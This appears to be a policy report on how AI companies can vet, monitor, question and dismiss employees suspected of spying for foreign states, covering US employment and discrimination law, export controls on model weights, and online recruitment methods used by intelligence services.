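- Most employers may not use credit reports, but there is an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover most AI researchers.
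- A company whose own staff search public records must usually give the candidate copies of what they find.

References add little, because many former employers confirm only dates and job titles for fear of a lawsuit. A company can also read a candidate's publications and search foreign company registers, which may show a directorship the candidate did not disclose.

These checks mostly look for past trouble, so a foreign intelligence service has good reason to choose people who have none. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder, had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. An ordinary background check would probably have been reassuring.

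The most useful records belong to the government, and an AI company cannot query them.

| Government record | What it could show | What a company has instead |
|---|---|---|
| FBI criminal-history and fingerprint files | Arrests and convictions across the country | Court records, often searched county by county |
| FBI investigative files and the terrorist watchlist | Whether the person has come up in an earlier case | Nothing |
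| CIA and NSA reporting | Whether a foreign service is discussing the person | Nothing, unless an agency gives a defensive briefing |
| Treasury's suspicious activity reports | Unusual payments that a bank noticed | A credit report, which shows debts but not deposits |
| Visa and border-crossing records | Undeclared trips, or a different story told to a consulate | The employee's own account |
| Clearance records | An earlier denial, and the reasons for it | The employee's own account |

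Congress lets some private employers run FBI fingerprint checks. Banks can run them on their staff, and operators of nuclear power plants must run them before letting anyone work unescorted. No equivalent law covers people who handle model weights.

Companies can use two public tools. The government's Consolidated Screening List names people and firms under sanctions or export restrictions, though a competent intelligence service would not send someone on it. E-Verify compares a new employee's details with federal records to confirm the right to work, but an impostor using a real person's identity can pass. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic told investors it had been and would remain a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". Meeting candidates in person and checking that the person who starts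 work is the one who was interviewed may help more than checking another database.

#### After the first day

Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, told The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that the traditional approach is to verify someone's identity and then trust what they do. He has a product to sell, but Ding's history supports his point. Anthropic also warned in its filing that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join.

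A company can run new checks on existing staff. Federal law lets an employee give written permission once for the whole period of employment, but lawyers generally read California's law as requiring new permission for each report unless the company suspects misconduct. An employment contract can also require staff to disclose outside jobs, board seats, investments in competitors and payments from any government. Dwoskin and colleagues report that Alfozan was a part-time partner at a venture capital fund that aimed to expand the technology sector in the Middle East. A disclosure rule would alert a company to such a role, but many innocent engineers in San Francisco have similar ones.

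Employees' private lives are harder for a company to check. It can require notice before anyone takes a work laptop abroad. But California's constitution protects privacy against private companies as well as the government, so a demand for details of every holiday and foreign friend would need a strong justification. The penalty for a false answer is also weaker, because a company can dismiss an employee who lies to it but ordinarily cannot have them prosecuted for the lie.

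Most American employers can turn someone away on a vague doubt, provided the doubt does not rest on something the law protects. By contrast, a government agency that denies a clearance must normally give reasons and allow an appeal.

### Where the law limits the use of nationality

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by race or national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court held that national origin means the country a person or their ancestors came from, so a rule that favours US citizens does not automatically break the act. Such a rule does break it if the purpose or effect is to exclude people of a particular national origin. A laboratory that rejected Chinese visa holders but hired Indian ones would risk a discrimination claim.

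A second law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, forbids employers with more than three staff from preferring one citizenship status over another when they hire or dismiss people. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. It does not protect engineers on temporary work visas, so this law does not stop a company from rejecting all of them. They may have a claim under Section 1981, an older civil-rights statute that the federal appeals court covering California has read as protecting non-citizens.

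Both laws make exceptions for government requirements. Title VII allows an employer to reject someone who has not met a security requirement imposed under a statute or executive order. Section 1324b allows an employer to require citizenship to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. A laboratory can therefore reserve a classified Pentagon project for citizens, but it can't extend that requirement to the team training its commercial model.

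These laws also make it risky for employers to copy the clearance questionnaire. If an employer asks candidates where their parents live and what passports they hold, any rejected candidate could use those questions as evidence in a lawsuit. It is safer to ask everyone in a sensitive job whether a foreign government pays them or has tried to pressure them. This question covers part of Guideline B, but it depends on an honest answer.

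Britain's Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race, which makes a preference for British citizens harder to defend than a preference for Americans in the United States. But the act is looser than American law in one respect, because it permits proportionate measures to safeguard national security, and private employers can in principle rely on that exception.

### Export rules and model weights

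Export controls are the most likely source of a legal duty to treat foreign staff differently. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company may need a licence to show controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, even in the United States. The rules treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign persons.

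The rule applies only to controlled technology. This includes designs for advanced AI chips, so the rule affects laboratories that develop their own chips. General methods for training language models are ordinarily not controlled, and published research is exempt.

An AI company can generally let a Chinese engineer on a work visa handle its model weights without a licence, because weights are no longer on the control list. The Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but left out open-weight models and those trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A new rule removed the control on weights from November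 19, 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. The new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips but does not replace the control on weights.

The government can still impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* in Business Standard. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered its own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

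The government was apparently worried about a way around the models' safeguards against hacking, not about spies on the staff. But the order could have kept some engineers away from a model they had helped build. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention an exemption for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

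The law firm Mayer Brown doubted the letter's legal basis. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued. In August five Democratic senators called the administration's approach to limiting access to models "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

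The State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter. They cover technical data about items on a list of military equipment, which includes rockets and many spacecraft. The State Department ordinarily refuses licences for Chinese citizens. General-purpose AI models are not on the list, but a model adapted for a particular weapon could fall under the rules, as could training data that includes controlled designs.

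### Can SpaceX hire Chinese nationals?

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that AI laboratories do little vetting, while defence contractors such as SpaceX face strict background checks and restrictions on hiring foreign nationals, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

He is roughly right about SpaceX's engineering jobs, but ITAR restricts access to technical data rather than banning the employment of Chinese nationals. A Chinese citizen on a work visa could not realistically design rocket engines, but could take a job that involves no controlled data. A Chinese citizen with a green card counts as a US person and may see the same drawings as an American colleague.

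A company can also be sued for screening too strictly. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and refused to hire them. Export law treats both groups like citizens. The department dropped the case in 2025 without a ruling on the merits.

The contrast also exists within one company, which NDTV calls SpaceXAI and lists among the leading AI laboratories. The rules that bar a Chinese visa holder from seeing its rocket designs do not automatically prevent access to its language models.

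Coxon is also right that AI companies can hire Chinese nationals, though he did not mention that discrimination law would often make it unlawful to refuse them because of their origin. His claim that the companies run no background checks, reported in Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), is doubtful. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, and Anthropic says it vets its staff strictly. Coxon admitted he was no expert in security procedures. He may have meant that nobody investigated him as the government would have, which is almost certainly true.

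### The dispute over foreign-born staff

Several Trump administration officials see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a national security vulnerability, The Wall Street Journal reported. The fullest argument for excluding Chinese nationals concerns the Energy Department's national laboratories rather than AI companies. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the department to bar Chinese citizens from them, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. The senators argued that vetting cannot remove the risk, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing intimidates people abroad. About 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year, which the senators considered too many for the department to check properly.

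In June two of the senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, pressed the case again and promoted the GATE Act, a bill to limit access, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). The government owns the national laboratories and can decide who enters them. A private company that adopted the same ban without a law authorizing it would probably violate Title VII.

The senators' concern about coercion is reasonable, and the clearance system also treats it as a serious risk. An engineer whose parents live in Shanghai, however loyal he is, may face threats that a colleague from Ohio never will. This risk comes from his family ties rather than his citizenship, so it remains after he becomes an American, while a Chinese citizen with no close family left in China may hardly face it.

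The known cases suggest that nationality is a poor filter. Ding had been a permanent resident for about a year when his uploads began, and Alfozan is a Saudi with a green card, so the export rules would have treated both as US persons. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have excluded Alfozan, and one of the men charged with spying on Twitter users for Saudi Arabia was an American citizen. These few cases include only people who were caught or accused, so they can't show how common spying is in any group, but they do show that a foreign intelligence service can get around a rule based on nationality.

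A ban would also remove many innocent people. Suppose one in every hundred Chinese engineers at a laboratory were passing on secrets, a rate that no public evidence supports. If the company excluded all of them, it would lose 99 honest engineers for each spy, and the foreign service could then recruit someone else.

The companies could not easily replace those engineers. In 2022, researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States and Americans made up 37%, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo cited in Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. The figures classify people by where they took their first degree, so the Chinese share includes some who are now American citizens. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, has called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wants a faster path to citizenship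 for them. OpenAI needs to recruit them, but the figures support her view of their importance.

Suspicion alone can drive people away. Binsider describes Chinese technology workers who are reconsidering life in the United States, including an AI doctoral student who had waited more than 130 days for visa processing. Others had more direct reasons to worry. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a Chinese-born American professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for allegedly omitting information about his ties to China, but prosecutors dropped the case a year later.

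Coxon's remarks show how hard it is to keep the two questions apart. He said he was 90% sure that China had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he named nobody and offered no evidence beyond his own impressions and office talk, some of it in jest. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim "really irresponsible". Coxon rejected a witch hunt and said he did not want to stereotype Chinese people. He also said that a ban on Chinese citizens would probably come, and called this a little sad because they were his friends.

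### What senators asked the companies

On April 29, 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators asked each company how it vets and monitors people with privileged access, and how many people can reach its model weights or closely related assets. They also asked how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of those have such access, and which roles, if any, are closed to them. They requested written answers by May 26.

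The question about closed roles is awkward for a company. It looks careless to the senators if it answers that Chinese nationals may hold any job, but if it lists jobs closed to Chinese nationals, it may be admitting to discrimination unless a law or government contract requires each restriction. Ordinarily, no law or government contract requires such restrictions for weights that a company trained for its own commercial products.

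The companies have said little of substance in public about the matters the senators raised. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times in November that it used strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and OpenAI said it took protecting its technology, data and people "seriously and as a matter of national importance". Neither statement gives the number of people who can access the weights, which a company could disclose without mentioning anyone's nationality. That number would be more useful than a count of employees by nationality, because a foreign service could recruit anyone with access.

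## Noticing when a foreign service is cultivating an employee

A foreign service may need months or years to win over an employee, and a company that noticed the approach early could prevent a theft rather than investigate it afterward. But most cultivation happens where the company can't see it, on LinkedIn, in cafés and on private phones. The company's best source is usually the employee, who may not know that a friendly recruiter works for a foreign state.

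### How cultivation proceeds

Accounts of recruitment divide the process differently, but most include some version of the six stages below. The stages overlap, and an online recruiter may get through all of them in a few weeks.

| Stage | What the company could see | What the employee could see | What a government might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting: finding people with access | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | A foreign service discussing the company or its staff |
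| Assessing: learning what might persuade someone | Strangers asking colleagues about him | Friendly questions about work, money and family | The service's notes on him, if a source abroad obtains them |
| Befriending: building trust | Nothing, unless they use his work account | A new friend, client or recruiter | That the new friend works for a foreign service |
| First small request | A document opened for no obvious reason, if he needs one | The request | Messages on his private accounts, with a court order |
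| Payment or pressure | Perhaps an outside job he did not declare | The money, the gift or the threat | Bank records and transfers from abroad |
| Regular tasking: asking for particular secrets | Repeated access to files he does not need, or large copies | The tasks, and instructions for hiding them | Contact with his handlers |

A foreign service can easily identify AI researchers, because they sign their papers and list their employers online. Other targets take more effort to find. According to the Justice Department (2025), Yuance Chen, a Chinese citizen accused of working for the Ministry of State Security, photographed a noticeboard at a Navy recruitment centre in California. It listed the names, programmes and hometowns of recent recruits, most of whom gave their hometown as China. Chen appears to have sent the pictures to an intelligence officer in China, and the recruits had no way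 of knowing.

A foreign service assesses a potential recruit by working out what might persuade them to cooperate. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China in the United States, advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs. His handlers told him to find out whether his targets disliked their work, had money troubles or had children to support. A manager might know that an engineer dislikes his work, but many engineers do, so this is weak evidence that a foreign service is cultivating him.

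Some assessment is cruder. In November 2026 prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian accused of spying on staff at a Palo Alto defence technology company that assists Ukraine. His handlers allegedly told him to find employees in a nearby coffee shop and photograph their laptop screens. They also allegedly had him leave his own laptop near the company so they could connect to it remotely and try to collect information from employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026). WFTV's *Russian national accused of spying on employees of Silicon Valley* reports that agents found a notebook at his home with employees' addresses and detailed career profiles. The company's own logs would have recorded little or none of this activity.

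Cultivating an employee can take years. The complaint against Chen alleges that the ministry first told him to contact a Navy employee over social media in 2022. It alleges that in 2025 he arranged to tour an aircraft carrier, the USS Abraham Lincoln, with that employee and sent the ministry information about the employee. Any visitor log of the tour would have shown only that someone had brought a guest aboard.

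A recruiter's first request is usually small, and its purpose may only be to see whether the employee will agree. In 2017 a Chinese university invited an engineer at GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker, to give a talk in Nanjing. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer using a false name, paid his travel costs and a stipend. By early 2018 Xu was asking for design information, and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. By then the FBI had learned of the trip, and the engineer was cooperating with its agents.

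Payment rewards the employee and also traps him, because he now has something to hide from his employer. The money does not have to pass through a bank. Prosecutors say that in 2022 Chen and another accused agent, Liren Lai, arranged for people to leave a backpack holding at least $10,000 in a locker at a recreation centre in Livermore, California. A service that threatens an employee's relatives instead of paying him leaves no money to trace.

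A company's logs are most useful once an employee starts looking for particular secrets, but by then he may already have handed some over. Other spies contact the foreign service themselves, without being cultivated. Pentagon researchers who studied Americans caught spying since the Second World War found that more had volunteered than had been recruited. A company that watched only for approaches from outside would miss these volunteers.

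### Recruitment through job sites

Foreign intelligence officers can now do online much of the recruiting work that once required a meeting. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, described the method in a March video (FBI, 2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, he said that foreign officers set up online consulting companies, often with AI-generated identities, and commission something harmless, such as a research paper. Later they ask for classified data or company secrets. Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the video, puts the usual fee at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Rozhavsky also said that AI has removed the awkward English that used to expose some of these recruiters.

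A fuller account appeared on June 3, when the FBI and its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint bulletin, the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. It concerns China's military intelligence services and sets out how they proceed:

1. Recruiters place job adverts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and rank the CVs they receive by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information.
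2. If they interview an applicant, they do it by video, conceal who they are and may start asking about government contacts.
3. The applicant writes a trial report, for example on China's relations with another country or on international trade.
4. The recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for further reports, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app.
5. Payment arrives through services such as PayPal or Western Union, or in cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the recruit has never met. More sensitive information may bring more money.

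If the employee used his own phone and computer, his employer would probably see none of these steps. The company's first record might be his search for a document the client had asked about.

The agencies said there were thousands of such adverts, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. A week after the bulletin, the Justice Department announced it had seized 13 websites of fake consultancies, created since November 2023. The people behind the consultancies used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements. They advertised on several job sites, including Wellfound, which specialises in startups. They have denied that any foreign government was involved.

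These sites may be a small part of a larger operation. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told CNN that investigators had found more than 100 other domains with similar characteristics, according to Yeni Şafak's *Suspected Chinese operatives used fake firms to target US officials*. But similar websites may have different owners, and fraudsters with no link to a state also build fake companies.

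Almost all the published examples involve officials, soldiers and policy specialists. The Government of Canada's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms being used* (2026) reports that applicants often have no direct access to classified material, and that recruiters press them for "non-public" information instead. AI engineers have plenty of non-public information, and Rozhavsky listed source code and research data among the things foreign services want from companies, so the method could plausibly work on AI staff. But there is little public evidence that a fake consultancy has recruited any.

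MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned about professional networking sites for years. In 2023 its head, Ken McCallum, said Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025) reports that in November 2025 MI5 alerted Parliament that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn "to conduct outreach at scale" for the Ministry of State Security. MI5 advised politicians and their staff to be wary of free trips to China and consultancy fees paid in cryptocurrency, according to NDTV's *MI5 warns UK lawmakers of Chinese spies posing as headhunters on LinkedIn*. Britain also runs a public campaign, Think Before You Link, which the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Online Targeting of USG Employees* (2025) recommends to US government employees.

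### Why a recruitment attempt can look like a job offer

MI5's alert named two LinkedIn profiles. MI5 believed the people behind them were "legitimate headhunters" working for Chinese intelligence officials, according to The Nightly's *UK spy agency MI5 warns MPs over Chinese recruitment ‘headhunters’ using LinkedIn*. If so, anyone who checked would have found that they were real headhunters, and a headhunter might not even know who the client is.

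An ordinary foreign employer recruits much like a foreign intelligence service. Its recruiter writes to an engineer unprompted, praises his papers, offers a high salary and sets a test task. The recruiter may also ask for a confidentiality agreement, pay for a flight and move the conversation to WhatsApp or WeChat because everyone in his country uses it. The engineer keeps the contact from his manager, as people looking for another job usually do, so his secrecy is weak evidence of anything worse than a job search.

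It can also be hard to tell whether a job offer is ordinary recruitment or an attempt to steal secrets, because any company that hires an engineer from a rival wants some of what he knows. A Chinese laboratory that hires him for his skill is competing for talent, but if it asks him to bring the training code, it is asking him to commit a crime. That request may come in a single sentence on a private call, or months after an honest offer. Ding's job offer came from a real startup. An intelligence service can also approach a real company later and ask for whatever the new employee has told the company.

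Some signs help distinguish a foreign service's approach from a legitimate consulting offer. ClearanceJobs' *FBI seizes 13 fake consulting websites used to target security clearance holders* (2026) lists vague job descriptions as a warning sign, but notes that many consulting offers are legitimate. Stronger signs are probably a client nobody will name, money from a stranger's account and a request for unpublished information about the employee's company. A real employer will normally say who it is before it pays anyone. But only the employee sees these signs, not the company, and some appear only after the employee has accepted money.

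According to Citizen Portal, Rozhavsky said an unsolicited request to write a white paper or give advice usually comes from a foreign intelligence officer or an agent of one. This may be a reasonable rule for an official with a security clearance, but investors and market researchers also pay AI engineers for advice, so most requests engineers receive are probably innocent. If a company repeated the rule word for word, its staff would soon stop believing it.

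Recruits may not realise that a foreign service has approached them, even after they have passed it information. Some of the former analysts, civilian employees and serving soldiers caught passing information thought their contacts were genuine employers or clients, according to Nextgov's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026). Such a person could honestly deny any contact with a foreign service, so a company will learn more by asking who else has paid him and for what.

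### What AI companies tell their staff

OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a spy befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, Mint reports. The spy regularly brings a child to the playground, gets to know an employee who is there with their own child, and mixes questions about work with small talk. Company leaders have also warned staff about people who offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce them. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, but the details are not public.

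Some OpenAI sessions cover "honey pots", agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. In one story trainers tell, a foreign service sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he declined, it sent a red-haired woman, and finally a young man. Most engineers, though, are probably more likely to get an offer of paid consulting, which is much easier to mistake for something normal.

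Other advice aims to make employees harder to identify and spy on. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners or kitchen staff. It repeats this advice on Slack. The Palo Alto case suggests privacy screens are worth having, since D'iu allegedly photographed laptops in a café. Hiding the logo helps less if the employee names the company on LinkedIn.

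Training is most useful if staff report what they notice to someone who knows what to do with it. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security, and it has also hired from the CIA, according to Constantin. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. These hires will recognise some approaches that an ordinary security manager would miss. But they no longer have access to the government's files, and they can only judge the information that reaches them.

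### The other ways a company could find out

Reports from employees are the only way a company regularly learns of a recruitment attempt in its early stages. In 2026 someone claiming to work for Nimbus Hub Strategic Consulting, a Hong Kong firm, offered a staff member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party $10,000 for policy insights. According to FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026), the staff member told his supervisors, and the committee let him keep talking to the recruiters to learn how they worked. A company should speak to the FBI before trying this, because continuing the contact could disrupt an investigation the company doesn't know about.

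Reports are more useful when someone compares them. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee, received $1,200 for writing a paper from public sources for a purported Malaysian think tank. He learned from former colleagues that the think tank did not exist and that its representative had also contacted other Pentagon staff, according to a CNN investigation that LB.ua (2026) summarised. An AI company could make such comparisons deliberately. If one recruiter sends flattering messages to thirty engineers who all work on the same unreleased model, a security team that received ten of those messages would see that the recruiter was targeting people on that model, which an engineer could not tell from one message.

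Many employees will not report a suspicious contact. An engineer who reports a recruiter may have to admit that he was looking for another job. An engineer on a work visa may fear that a report will make him a suspect, and one who has already taken money has even more to lose. A company can make reporting less risky by promising that it will not harm anyone's career, and by keeping the reports away from managers who set pay. It can't promise that no report will lead to an investigation, because some reports will describe real attempts by a foreign service to recruit an employee.

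Travel briefings are a useful time to ask the same questions. Before a work trip, security staff can explain how approaches usually happen, lend the traveller a laptop with nothing sensitive on it and ask who is paying for the journey, which would have been a good question for the GE engineer. Afterwards they can ask who got in touch. Briefings can easily cover conferences and client visits, but an approach may come during a family holiday, which an employer can ask much less about.

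Requiring employees to declare outside jobs and payments can help even when a recruited employee lies. The lie gives the company a reason to dismiss him without proving espionage, and gives investigators a statement to compare with other evidence. Declarations also clear many people quickly, since an engineer who has listed his advisory role at a friend's startup is probably not concealing it for a foreign service.

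Checks of public sources, such as company registers and patent filings, can supply that other evidence, and might have exposed Ding's company in China sooner. The checker needs to read the language and be careful with names, because thousands of people may share a Chinese name once it is written in Roman letters. Some Chinese business databases have also restricted access from abroad since about 2023. An employer would have to check everyone in a given sensitive job, because searching only for employees with Chinese names would invite a discrimination claim.

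Only a government can detect some approaches. In 2026 it emerged that US surveillance of Alice Huang, a former executive of an important Nvidia customer in Singapore, had picked up signs of an intimate relationship with Jensen Huang (no relation), then Nvidia's chief executive. According to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* (2026), some officials suspected that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to gather information and influence his thinking on chip sales. Nvidia had at first described their dealings as routine contact between a chief executive and a customer.

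Nobody has proved that this was cultivation. Beijing denied that she was a spy, and Reuters could not verify the claim. On November 12, the day Huang resigned, the attorney general said the Justice Department had not decided whether she was one, according to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026). Chakraborty reported in *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair* that prosecutors had charged nobody, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that secrets had been lost. Chief executives routinely meet large customers. The suspicion depended on knowing something about this customer, and an employer has few lawful ways to learn it.

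### How cases come to light

Companies would benefit from knowing which of these channels has exposed the most cases, but good figures are hard to find. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has listed 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. It sorted them by who was responsible and what they wanted, but did not count who noticed first.

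Figures on ordinary workplace fraud are better and may be a rough guide. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases for its 2024 report and found that tips exposed 43% of them, about three times as many as any other method. Slightly more than half of the tips came from employees. Espionage probably produces fewer tips, because colleagues may notice missing money, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

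The individual cases came to light in different ways. The congressional staffer reported the approach himself. In another case from CNN's investigation, a stranger on LinkedIn offered a consultant up to $1,000 for reports. The consultant recorded their video call and gave the recording to the FBI. In September 2026, an employee of the Palo Alto company called the police after a driver followed them for nearly 30 miles from the office, and the police contacted D'iu. He changed his car and phone number and left the state for a time, but the FBI arrested him on October 30. It is unclear whether the employee's call started the FBI's investigation. Someone outside Google exposed Ding's work in China, and the suspicion about Alice Huang came from interception.

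Nobody should calculate percentages from five cases that reached the newspapers. Even a complete list of prosecutions would be misleading, for several reasons:

- Successful spies do not appear on it.
- An engineer who reports the first odd message stops the case before there is a crime to prosecute, so the list undercounts staff reports.
- Companies dismiss some suspects quietly to avoid bad publicity.
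- Agencies protect their sources, so an investigation that began with an intercepted call may appear in court as one that began with a company's logs.

The third and fourth of these make it especially hard to compare companies' findings with governments'. There are also far fewer prosecutions than approaches. Nextgov counted at least five US cases in 2025 in which prosecutors accused current or former government personnel of passing information to foreign services, while MI5 put the number of online approaches in Britain in the tens of thousands. The two figures cover different countries and periods, but most approaches evidently never lead to a trial.

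### How many alarms would be false

Because few employees are being cultivated at any time, even a good warning system will mostly flag people who aren't. As an invented example, a company has 5,000 staff, and foreign services are cultivating five of them. Its warning system, which combines telemetry, declarations and staff reports, flags 80% of the people being cultivated and 1% of everyone else. It would therefore flag four of the five, along with about 50 other employees.

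| | Being cultivated | Not being cultivated | Share who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the company | 4 | about 50 | about 7% |
| Flagged, and matched in intelligence files | 2 | about 0.25 | about 89% |

The company now has about 54 names and can't tell which four are real cases. If it dismissed everyone on the list, it would lose about 50 innocent people and still miss the fifth real case, whom the system never flagged.

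Suppose a government agency checks the 54 names against its intelligence files, which contain half of the real cases and, by mistake or coincidence, one in 200 of the false ones. This leaves two real cases and, on average, 0.25 false ones, so a name flagged by both the company and the agency is a real case about 89% of the time. The second check helps this much because the two sources are independent. If the agency's files listed people only because they had relatives in China, and the company's system flagged them for the same reason, the second check would add much less.

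The result also depends heavily on numbers no company knows. If foreign services were cultivating only one employee instead of five, fewer than 2% of the company's alarms would be correct. If the company could cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, it would flag about five innocent people alongside the four real cases, and 44% of its alarms would be correct. A false-alarm rate that low is hard to achieve because a recruitment attempt looks so much like a job offer. The 80% detection rate is also optimistic for a system that has so little information about the early stages.

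The problem gets worse over time. If the company ran its system every month and flagged a different 1% each time, it would have about 600 false alarms in a year. Investigators who have cleared several hundred innocent colleagues are likely to investigate the next person flagged less carefully.

The check against intelligence files can also miss real cases. It finds no match for two of the four real cases that the company had correctly flagged, perhaps because the foreign service uses a recruiter whom no agency has identified. If the company treats the lack of a match as proof of innocence, it will stop looking at those two cases.

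## Questioning, suspending and dismissing a suspect

When an alert or a colleague's tip leads a company to suspect an employee, the company eventually has to ask him for an explanation. An American employer can require an interview and dismiss anyone who refuses. But it cannot keep an employee in the room or search his phone without his consent, and a guilty employee will learn from the interview that he is under suspicion while he is still free to leave the country.

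### What an employer may do

In every US state except Montana, employment is ordinarily "at will", so either side may end it at any time without giving a reason. A company can therefore require an employee to answer questions about his work and dismiss him if he stays silent. The Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate oneself restricts the government and does not protect a job at a private company.

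A company can dismiss a suspect without proving its suspicion. Some senior employees have contracts that allow dismissal only for good cause, but California's supreme court held in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998) that an employer meets that standard if it honestly and reasonably believes, after a proper investigation, that the employee did wrong. But a company that publicly calls a former employee a spy may have to defend a libel suit.

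Suspension on full pay is often a better first step than dismissal. A suspended employee still works for the company, so it can continue to require his cooperation. The case for suspension is stronger if he holds an H-1B work visa. After a dismissal he ordinarily has no more than 60 days to find a new sponsor, change his status or leave the country, so dismissing him may hasten a departure that investigators want to prevent.

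The company may also take back its laptop, phone and badge from the suspect, copy the devices' contents and close his accounts. It should do this before the interview ends, since a person who knows he is a suspect may start deleting files, as Ding did before Google locked his laptop. But suddenly losing access also warns a suspect, so OpenAI reduced one suspect's access gradually in 2026.

European employers have less freedom. In Britain, an employee with two years' service, or six months' from January 2027, can claim unfair dismissal, and the employer must show that it reasonably believed the employee had committed misconduct, based on a reasonable investigation. German law allows dismissal on strong suspicion alone, but the employer must first hear the employee's side and consult the works council, if there is one.

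### Company lawyers and union representatives

Lawyers often conduct these interviews, because the company may then be able to keep the conversation out of court as privileged. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The lawyer starts with an "Upjohn warning", which tells the employee that she represents the company and not him, that the privilege belongs to the company, and that the company may pass on what he says, including to the FBI, without his agreement.

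A company that gives the warning badly may have trouble using the answers. In 2006, lawyers for the chipmaker Broadcom questioned its finance chief, William Ruehle, about backdated stock options. A trial judge later excluded his statements because he had reasonably thought the lawyers represented him too. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2009, but only because Ruehle had known the company would share his answers with its auditors.

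Lying to a company's lawyer is not ordinarily a crime, but it can be if the lie is meant to reach the government. In 2004 former executives of Computer Associates, a software company, pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after they gave the company's outside lawyers a false account they knew would reach federal investigators.

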